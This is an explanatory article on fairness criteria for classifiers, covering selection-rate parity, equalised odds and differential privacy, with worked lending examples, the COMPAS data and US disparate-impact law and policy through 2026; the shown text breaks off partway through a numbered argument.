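# Equalised odds, selection-rate parity and the effect of differential privacy on both

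## Groups, error rates and the differential privacy guarantee

Selection-rate parity and equalised odds are two statistical criteria for judging whether an algorithm that accepts or rejects people treats different groups alike. Selection-rate parity holds when the algorithm accepts the same share of every group. Equalised odds holds when its error rates are the same for every group, meaning that it accepts qualified people at the same rate in each group, and likewise for unqualified people. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation, and engineers usually meet it by adding random noise. The noise can change whom the algorithm accepts, or make an auditor's data about its decisions less accurate. Either way, it changes how far the algorithm appears to fall short of each criterion, and it can reduce one shortfall while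 increasing the other.

### The four-cell table

A binary classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that takes facts about a person and returns a positive or negative prediction. The true label is the fact the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups being compared.

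Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would repay. In both groups, the lender's classifier accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Each group can be divided into four cells by the classifier's decision and the true label, which is whether the applicant would repay.

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
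|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 50 | 160 | 80 |
| Rejected | 100 | 450 | 40 | 720 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

Accepted applicants who would repay are true positives (TP), and accepted applicants who would default are false positives (FP). Rejected applicants who would have repaid are false negatives (FN), and rejected applicants who would have defaulted are true negatives (TN). All the rates in this subject are calculated from these four counts.

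| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Youden's index, J | TPR − FPR | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The denominators matter. TPR counts only people who would repay and FPR only people who would default, so neither depends on how many of each a group contains. The selection rate does depend on it:

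selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × J

The selection rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 for group A and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24 for group B. The lender's classifier therefore has a selection-rate gap of 0.21, even though it satisfies equalised odds exactly. With more than two groups, a common summary is the largest difference in selection rate between any two of them. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* uses an invented hiring dataset in which a model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points.

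Youden's index (J) measures how much the predictions depend on the true label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank whose classifier accepts 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, among both young and experienced workers. J is therefore zero, and the classifier is no better than a lottery at identifying who would repay. The two groups have the same error rates. They also have the same selection rate, since the bank accepts 600 of 2,000 young applicants and 1,800 of 6,000 experienced ones.

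ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examines a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. It compares defendants' scores with their new arrests over the following two years in Broward County, Florida. A positive here is a score above "low", which is unfavourable to the defendant. Among 3,696 Black defendants, the base rate was 0.51, the selection rate 0.59, the TPR 0.72 and the FPR 0.45. Among 2,454 white defendants, the figures were 0.39, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.23. TPR and FPR both differ by about 0.2 between the groups, but J is nearly the same, at 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants. On this measure, the tool separates defendants who were later arrested from those who were not about equally well in each group. However, it gives Black defendants scores above "low" more often, whether or not they were later arrested.

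An auditor can compute selection rates from decisions alone, but TPR and FPR also require true labels, which may be missing or misleading. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Even a recorded label may not measure what people think it does. The COMPAS label is re-arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). If that distortion differs by race, a classifier with equal measured error rates across racial groups may have unequal true error rates.

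### What differential privacy guarantees

Through an attack called membership inference, an outsider can work out from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was used to train it. That knowledge alone can do harm. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) give the example of COMPAS, a dataset in which a person's presence reveals a criminal case.

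Differential privacy (DP) limits such attacks by limiting what any one record can do. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M could be a simple count, or it could be the whole training of a neural network, with the network's weights as its output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

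Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Either dataset can play the part of D, so the bound works in both directions. The number ε is the privacy budget.

These examples assume δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so if an outcome has a 10% chance without your record, adding your record can raise that to 11% at most. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and 10% can become 27%. At ε = 5 it is 148, and 10% can become near certainty. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that you are in the data can, after seeing the output, be at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.3% sure at ε = 5.

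These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall far short of them, which is partly why practitioners use larger values of ε than the bounds alone would suggest. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in March 2025, described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It also noted that many deployments use values up to 20, and that experiments at the higher end have not always found meaningful privacy. According to *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025), deep learning practitioners often relax ε to 10.

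The second parameter, δ, allows the bound to fail with some probability, which must be very small. Karmitsa and colleagues give the example of a procedure that publishes the full record of one person picked at random from n people. This procedure passes the test once δ exceeds 1/n, although it is plainly not private. With the lender's 2,000 applicants, δ should therefore be far below 0.0005.

Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so adding a random number from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with tails that thin out exponentially) of scale 1/ε is enough to guarantee ε-differential privacy. If the lender publishes the number of acceptances in group B this way, the published figure will differ from the true 240 by an average of 1 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1. An error of 10 shifts the selection rate by 0.01. In a subgroup of 22 people, like one in the hiring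 example above, an average error of 10 would make the count unusable.

The ε values of successive analyses of the same records add up. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1, so a lender who checks selection rates, then error rates, then the same rates again next month uses more of its privacy budget each time. Under the post-processing property, any further computation on a differentially private output of M keeps the same (ε, δ) guarantee, provided that it does not use the original data again. A lender can therefore round a noisy count, or move the acceptance threshold of a privately trained model, without using more of the budget. If it picks the new threshold by looking at the raw records again, that step needs its own budget.

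Differential privacy bounds the effect of including a person's record in the data. It does not prevent conclusions that anyone could have drawn without that record, though newcomers often assume it does. For example, if a lender learns from a private model that people in some line of work seldom repay loans, it can apply that finding to an applicant whose record was never in the data.

### Where the noise enters, and who adds it

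Noise can enter during training, usually through DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise at every step. It can also enter through the data, when the holder releases a synthetic table that imitates the real one under a privacy guarantee and others train ordinary classifiers on it. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so any classifier trained only on the synthetic table inherits the table's guarantee. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks fairness methods in this setting.

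Group labels are a third place where noise can enter. An organisation may hold accurate incomes and repayment histories but only a noisy record of who belongs to which group. The last place is published counts, as when an auditor releases noisy versions of the four cells. Noise in these counts affects only the gap that readers of the audit can calculate, whereas noise in training or in the data changes the decisions themselves. Noisy group labels can change the decisions if someone uses them to adjust the classifier, but affect only the measured gap if someone uses them just to check it.

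It also matters who adds the noise. In central DP, people hand their true records to a trusted data holder, which adds noise to whatever it releases. The US Census Bureau works this way. In local DP, nobody has to trust the holder, because each person randomises their own record before sending it. Google has collected browser settings from Chrome users this way, and Apple has collected statistics on emoji use.

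Local DP gives much less accurate results than central DP. Karmitsa and colleagues use the example of a health survey of 1,000 people, 600 of whom have some condition. If a trusted agency adds Laplace noise to the total at ε ≈ 1.1, the published figure has a standard error of about 1.3 people. If instead each respondent uses private coin tosses to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random (a form of randomised response), the same ε gives a standard error of about 27. The difference grows with the size of the survey, because the local method adds separate noise for every respondent while the central method adds noise once. Sensitive attributes are still a natural candidate for local protection, since people may be unwilling to tell a lender or an employer their race.

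### The datasets

Most experiments on privacy and fairness use a handful of public datasets.

- Adult holds 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- ACS Income is a modern replacement with the same task. Ding, Hardt and colleagues built it for *Retiring Adult* (2021) from the bureau's American Community Survey, and the 2018 national version has about 1.66 million people.
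- ACS Employment comes from the same survey and the same paper; the task is to predict whether a person aged 16 to 90 has a job.
- COMPAS, in this sense, means ProPublica's file of Broward County defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, with re-arrest within two years as the label.
- LSAC, also known as Law School, follows students who entered US law schools in autumn 1991, the class that the Law School Admission Council tracked for LSAC's *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998); the usual task is to predict who passes the bar exam.
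- CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Experimenters choose one attribute to predict: in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) it is "Attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute.

A privacy experiment on these files measures how much the noise degrades the results, but it doesn't protect the people in them. Anyone can already download the files, and the COMPAS one includes defendants' names.

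Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that Adult was the dominant dataset, appearing in 118 of them, compared with 81 for COMPAS, 17 for Law School and 16 for CelebA. This is unfortunate, because Adult is an odd dataset. Its positives are people who earned more than $50,000, and Ding and colleagues showed that this was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Positives are therefore rare in those groups. A simple model classifies 93% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall, mostly because predicting "no" is usually correct for women. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000, the fairness gaps varied substantially with the cut-off. When they used one training method to enforce selection-rate parity, the gap in TPR between groups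 rose steadily as the cut-off increased.

Studies that use the same dataset can also define the task differently. *Where to Intervene?* sets the ACS Income cut-off at the median, about $38,000, while Santana de Oliveira and colleagues keep $50,000 and use a tenth of the 2018 California sample. These choices change the base rates, and with them the selection-rate gap that even a perfect classifier would have. Results from one dataset also often fail to hold on another. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods for reducing unfairness on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. The ranking of the methods varied across combinations, and none was consistently best. A finding about privacy and fairness that rests on Adult alone therefore deserves considerable caution.

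## Selection-rate parity

Selection-rate parity requires a classifier's predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. Write Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and S for the group. The criterion is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

When selection-rate parity holds, knowing that the lender accepted someone doesn't change the probability that they belong to a particular group. Equivalently, each group's share of the acceptances equals its share of the applicants. Bargh and colleagues prove the equivalence because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for the second version, which it calls representativity, when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. In the lending example, group B makes up half of the 2,000 applicants but only 35% of the acceptances (240 of 690).

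Two common measures of how far a classifier falls short of parity are the difference between the groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates. The difference, or selection-rate gap, is 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21 for the lender. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, giving 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53. Perfect parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The difference and the ratio can disagree about which of two classifiers is worse. A classifier that selects 2% of group A and 1% of group B has a difference of only 0.01 but a ratio of 0.5. One that selects 90% and 80% has a difference of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.89. The ratio also depends on which outcome you count. The lender rejects 55% of group A and 76% of group B. The difference is still 0.21, but the ratio is 0.72 instead of 0.53. US employment regulators use the ratio. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*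 (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) points out that many computer scientists prefer the difference.

Conditional parity is a weaker-sounding relative that compares only people who are alike in some stated respect, such as income. Suppose the lender accepts 60% of high earners and 20% of low earners, whichever group they come from. If 625 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are high earners, it accepts 375 + 75 = 450 of them. If only 100 of the 1,000 in group B are, it accepts 60 + 180 = 240. Conditional parity given income then holds exactly, and the selection-rate difference is still 0.21. Whether that excuses the lender depends on whether income is a fair thing to condition on. If past discrimination held down wages in group B, conditioning on income hides its effects. (If the stated respect is the true label itself, conditional parity becomes equalised odds.)

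The main practical advantage of selection-rate parity is that it needs no true labels. Bargh and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which officials checked whether students who received a government grant were eligible for it. An agency that investigates only some students doesn't learn how many of the others were ineligible, so it can't calculate error rates for the whole population. But if it knows which group each student belongs to, it can calculate the share of each group it investigated.

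### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

The best-known legal use of selection rates is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, applies these guidelines to hiring and promotion. Under the rule, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The lender's ratio of 0.53 would be well below the 0.8 threshold if it came from a job test.

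The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. Agencies look first at the whole hiring process, and if it shows no adverse impact overall, they usually leave the individual steps alone.

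An employer that fails the test can still defend its procedure by validating it, for example with data showing that test scores predict important elements of job performance. The employer is also supposed to look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact. Under the guidelines, then, a gap in selection rates is a reason to demand an explanation. Selection-rate parity as computer scientists define it makes no exception for validated procedures, and Yeom and Tschantz criticise it for that. In May 2023 the EEOC extended the guidelines' reasoning to software in *Title VII and AI*, which discusses how the existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools.

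New York City has written the ratio into a rule on AI. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bans automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation. For each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category.

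The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979 compared with men, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. The only ratio under 0.8 appears when sex and race or ethnicity are combined. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, against 52.2% of white men, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are 0.7% of it, so the auditor could omit the only ratio under 0.8. Numbers this small are a problem for any use of the ratio, and random noise in published counts makes the problem worse.

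Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor computes the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample, and takes ratios of those shares. This is a fairly crude substitute for selection rates, because an employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants could have equal shares of each category above the median but interview very unequal shares of them.

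The law requires employers to publish these figures but sets no pass mark, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that it does not require employers to act on the results. Auditors may not guess anyone's race or sex from other data, so the calculation excludes people who don't disclose theirs, including 250 in the worked example. The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

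### US federal policy in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is based on the doctrine of disparate impact, which makes an employer liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The statute remains in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it.

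The change began in April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under a September 2025 memorandum, the EEOC closed its investigations of charges based only on disparate impact. One of these charges came from a former Amazon delivery driver, who alleged that strict quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more than men. She has sued the agency for dropping her case, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Other departments have rewritten their rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its civil rights regulations cover only intentional discrimination, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact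 rule* (2026) reported.

The most direct attack on the selection-rate test came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Its reasoning was that liability for unequal results, regardless of intent, pressures employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion's reading of the law, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that this particular practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap.

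Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by late October the EEOC had sent its proposed withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review. In July, the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the agency had not yet issued most of the changes on its regulatory agenda, and that several still needed public notice and comment before they could take effect.

These changes do not repeal the 1991 statute. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them. Ogletree Deakins points out that rescinding the guidelines would remove the safe harbour employers gain by validating a test, but not the liability itself. Employers in California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut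 and Minnesota still have good reason to calculate the ratio because, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, those states provide for disparate-impact claims under their own law.

The data for calculating selection-rate parity may become harder to get. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration proposed to end the annual reports in which tens of thousands of private employers break down their workforce by race and sex. New York City's rule takes its categories from the form used for these reports.

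### The argument from unreliable labels

Lawyers disagree about what a gap in selection rates is evidence of. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describing it as a test of whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. That supports investigating gaps in selection rates, but the argument for eliminating them needs stronger premises.

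Yeom and Tschantz use a framework that Friedler and co-authors introduced in 2016, which separates the construct, the observed label and the prediction. The construct is the quality the decision-maker cares about, the observed label is the recorded stand-in for it, and the prediction is the classifier's output. In the COMPAS data, for example, the construct is reoffending and the observed label is re-arrest. For a university that wants students who will succeed, the observed label may be whether they graduated within six years.

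Friedler and co-authors describe two opposed worldviews, or assumptions about how the construct relates to the observed labels. Under "what you see is what you get", the labels accurately reflect the construct. Under "we're all equal", the construct has no association with group membership, so any difference in the labels between groups comes from how people produced or recorded them. Yeom and Tschantz add that a classifier should not amplify disparity, so a gap in its selection rates is justified only if the construct has a gap at least as large.

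1. A gap in selection rates is justified only by an equally large gap in the construct.
2. The groups do not differ in the construct, even if their recorded labels differ.
3. Therefore the selection rates should not differ.

The same first premise leads to a different conclusion under the other worldview. The lender's records show base rates of 0.50 and 0.20. If these are accurate, the construct gap is 0.30, and a selection-rate difference of 0.21 does not amplify it. Yeom and Tschantz argue that this worldview leads to equalised odds instead. Two people who agree about what unfairness is can therefore choose different criteria because they disagree about how far to trust the data.

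The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which evidence of biased labels does not establish. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. This is a good reason to distrust arrest as a measure of offending, but it doesn't show that the underlying rates are equal. Suppose that the lender's records understate group B, and that 30% of its applicants would really repay instead of 20%. The construct gap is then 0.20. A selection-rate difference of 0.21 is slightly too large, but a difference of 0.15 would be acceptable, and the argument doesn't require a difference of zero. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither pure worldview is likely to be true in practice, and they propose a family of intermediate ones, with a parameter for how biased the data are against a group. Analysts usually can't observe the construct, so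 they have to get the parameter's value from outside the dataset.

The kind of label also matters. Bargh and colleagues think it can be realistic to trust repayment records, since they show whether people actually paid. They are more cautious about labels that record earlier human judgements, such as past hiring decisions, because these may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them.

Past discrimination can also affect a label without making it inaccurate. A group may repay loans less often because employers have underpaid its members for decades, in which case the label is accurate and so is a prediction that follows it. Someone can still want equal selection rates, but their reason would be that lenders should help to undo an injustice, not that the data are wrong. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, connects this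 to the general political question of how far to redistribute, and doubts that either side will win it outright. That seems right, but anyone who argues for parity should say which of the two reasons they have in mind, because better data could fix only inaccurate labels.

### A perfect classifier and a careless one

If the lender had a perfect classifier, which accepts everyone who would repay and no one else, it would accept 500 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The selection-rate difference would rise from 0.21 to 0.30, and the ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.40. By this criterion, eliminating all its mistakes would make the lender less fair. Critics find this absurd, and Yeom and Tschantz give a case where it is hard to disagree with them: a model that predicts physical strength would be close to useless if it had to classify equal shares of men and women as strong.

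Defenders of parity reply that the classifier is perfect only at predicting the recorded label. If the people who collected the data systematically disadvantaged one group, a perfect prediction reproduces that disadvantage. McNamara gives the example of profiling, where police watch some populations more closely because of earlier risk assessments and so distort the reoffending figures. The reply is convincing for re-arrest but less so for physical strength, which can be tested directly. Whether it is convincing for loans depends on the premises above.

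Selection-rate parity can also be a matter of degree. McNamara divides the gap in selection rates by the gap in base rates. The result is 0 under full parity and 1 for a perfect classifier, and the original lender scores 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. Someone who thinks the records exaggerate a real difference could reasonably aim for a value between 0 and 1.

In the second case, a classifier passes when it should fail. Yeom and Tschantz credit Dwork and co-authors (2012) with showing that a model can satisfy selection-rate parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. Suppose the lender keeps its original classifier for group A, where it accepts 450 people, and accepts 450 people from group B at random. Both selection rates are 0.45, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

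| | Group A, by classifier | Group B, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 400 | 90 |
| Accepted, would default | 50 | 360 |
| Rejected, would repay | 100 | 110 |
| Rejected, would default | 450 | 440 |

The figures for group B are averages over many draws. More than half of the people in group B who would repay get no loan, while 360 others in the group receive loans that they will default on. The lender's records will show that 80% of its borrowers from group B defaulted, compared with 11% from group A. A later manager could easily take that as proof that lending to group B is a mistake.

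A lender with plenty of data on group A and little on group B may do something like this unintentionally, just by lowering the threshold for group B until the selection rates match.

The lender's own interests should prevent this, since 360 bad loans are expensive, but that safeguard is much weaker where selection costs little. An employer could randomly pick applicants from one group for interviews, report an excellent impact ratio for its screening tool, and hire none of them. Local Law 144's calculation would not reveal this if the audit covered only the screening stage. The federal guidelines cover the whole process, but they require validation only after adverse impact is found, so an employer with equal final selection rates would usually not have to show that its test worked for both groups.

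Distrust of the labels was the best reply to the first case, but it does not answer this one, because a random draw is unrelated to the construct and to everything else about the applicants, not just to the recorded label. A defender of parity does better to concede that parity was never meant to be sufficient, and to add a second check. Conditional parity can provide one without any true labels. In the income example, the lender accepts 60% of high earners and 20% of low earners in group A, but uses a random draw that accepts about 45% of each in group B. The lender's decisions and the applicants' incomes are enough to show that a high earner has a markedly worse chance in group B than in group A.

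## Equalised odds

Equalised odds requires a classifier's predictions to be statistically independent of group membership among people with the same true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as a replacement for selection-rate parity. Write Y for the true label, with 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default. The criterion is

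Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, the equation sets the two groups' TPRs equal, and with y = 0, it sets their FPRs equal. The lender may still accept a larger share of group A, provided that this happens only because a larger share of group A would repay.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. The careless lender, which uses a real classifier for group A and a random draw for group B, does not, because its TPR and FPR are 0.80 and 0.10 in group A but both 0.45 in group B. Both results are the opposite of those under selection-rate parity.

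### Who bears each kind of error

Hardt and colleagues call TPR parity alone "equal opportunity". FPR parity alone is often called "predictive equality", a name that *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) traces to a 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and co-authors.

In lending, false negatives hurt applicants who are denied loans they would have repaid. False positives mostly cost the lender money, although Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that borrowers who default also suffer, through fees, penalties and damaged credit. Someone mainly worried about creditworthy applicants being turned away can therefore settle for equal opportunity.

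In pretrial detention, a positive usually means that the court detains the defendant. A false positive is a defendant who is jailed until trial but would have committed no crime if released. A false negative is a defendant who is released and commits a crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the harm from false negatives falls largely on the defendant's own community. FPR parity here protects defendants who would have done no harm. The FPRs of 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants were central to ProPublica's case against COMPAS. Some authors, including McNamara, call FPR parity "equality of opportunity" in this setting, so it helps to check which outcome a paper codes as positive.

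### Reporting two gaps as one number

Equalised odds involves two gaps, but software often reports a single figure. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, returns the larger of the two by default and their mean as an option. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) takes the mean of their absolute values. The choice can change which classifier looks fairer:

| | TPR gap | FPR gap | Larger gap | Mean gap |
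|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

By the larger gap, classifier 2 is better. By the mean, classifier 1 is.

A mean that keeps the plus and minus signs is much worse, because opposite differences can cancel out. In a GitHub discussion of Fairlearn's design, one participant was surprised that IBM's AIF360 toolkit would allow this. For the lender that accepts group B at random, the TPR gap is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 and the FPR gap is 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35, so the signed mean is zero. An auditor who relied on the signed mean and the selection-rate gap, which is also zero, would find nothing wrong.

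### Changing decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues satisfy equalised odds by post-processing, which means they leave the trained classifier alone and randomly change some of its decisions. Their method is easiest to follow on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical.

Each group is one point on the graph. Rejecting everyone puts a group at (0, 0) and accepting everyone puts it at (1, 1). Accepting people at random, with the same probability for everyone, puts it on the diagonal between those corners. Better classifiers lie closer to the top left. Equalised odds holds when the groups' points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height.

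The post-processing step uses only a person's group and the classifier's prediction. For each group, the lender sets two probabilities: the chance of accepting someone the classifier accepted, and the chance of accepting someone it rejected. Varying these from 0 to 1 lets the lender move the group's point anywhere in a parallelogram whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's own point, and the point the lender would get by reversing every decision. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender looks for the point with the lowest expected loss among those in both groups' parallelograms.

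With two groups there are four probabilities to choose. The expected loss and the constraints are both linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the best values. The program needs only the counts of people by group, prediction and true label, which is why Hardt and colleagues thought this step could be done under differential privacy.

Suppose the lender improves its classifier for group A, so that group A's FPR falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while its TPR stays at 0.80. Group B remains at FPR 0.10 and TPR 0.80. The lender now violates equalised odds, with an FPR gap of 0.05. Group B's parallelogram lies inside group A's, so the lender can move group A to group B's point but can't move group B to group A's. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best common point is FPR 0.10 and TPR 0.80.

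To move group A there, the lender keeps the classifier's prediction with probability k, accepts the person outright with probability a, and otherwise rejects them outright:

0.05k + a = 0.10

0.80k + a = 0.80

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.75k = 0.70, so k = 0.933 and a = 0.053. The remaining probability, 0.013, is the chance of outright rejection. Since k is also the new Youden's index divided by the old one (0.70 / 0.75), the lender has lost about 7% of the classifier's ability to tell the two kinds of applicant apart.

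Before the change, the lender accepted 400 people in group A who would repay and 25 who would default. Afterwards it accepts, on average, 400 who would repay and 50 who would default. About five applicants who would repay lose their loans at random, and five others gain them. Nothing changes for group B. The lender has achieved equalised odds entirely by making more errors in the better-served group, and the selection-rate gap has grown from 0.185 to 0.21. Equal opportunity would have required no change, since the TPRs already matched.

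If a bad loan costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a missed good one, the cheapest common point is (0, 0), where the lender satisfies equalised odds by rejecting everyone.

A lender with a numerical score has more options than one with only yes-or-no predictions. Each threshold gives a false-positive rate (FPR) and a true-positive rate (TPR), and these points form the group's ROC curve. The lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds. A point available to every group must lie on or below every group's curve, so at each FPR the lowest curve gives the highest TPR that all groups can share. For equal opportunity, a fixed threshold for each group is enough, without randomising. Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is the best possible prediction from the available features, no classifier that satisfies equalised odds has a lower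 expected loss than the best one obtained by post-processing the score.

### What the criterion costs

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They counted a borrower as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profits under different rules with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each race.

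| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Selection-rate parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Selection-rate parity reversed this disadvantage. Equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan, because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to classify. The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. The 82% cut-off refers to default on any account, and corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

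Equal opportunity is not always the cheap option. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that for some populations no classifier that satisfies it is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. One of their examples, recast as 800 loan applicants, looks like this:

| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
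| Group A, strong file | 200 | 160 |
| Group A, weak file | 200 | 150 |
| Group B, strong file | 100 | 75 |
| Group B, weak file | 300 | 135 |

Accepting everyone is correct for 520 of the 800 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate rule rejects only the 300 weak files in group B and is correct for 69%, but its TPR is 1 in group A and 75 / 210 = 0.36 in group B. To close that gap, the lender must accept more of the weak files in group B or reject good applicants in group A, and no combination of the two is more than 65% accurate. Accuracy falls because the files do not predict repayment well. If they predicted it perfectly, a perfect classifier would be possible and equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy.

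### The argument for equal error rates

The case for equalised odds can be set out in four steps.

1. People who are alike in the respect that matters to a decision should have the same chance of a favourable outcome, whatever their group.
2. The recorded true label captures that respect.
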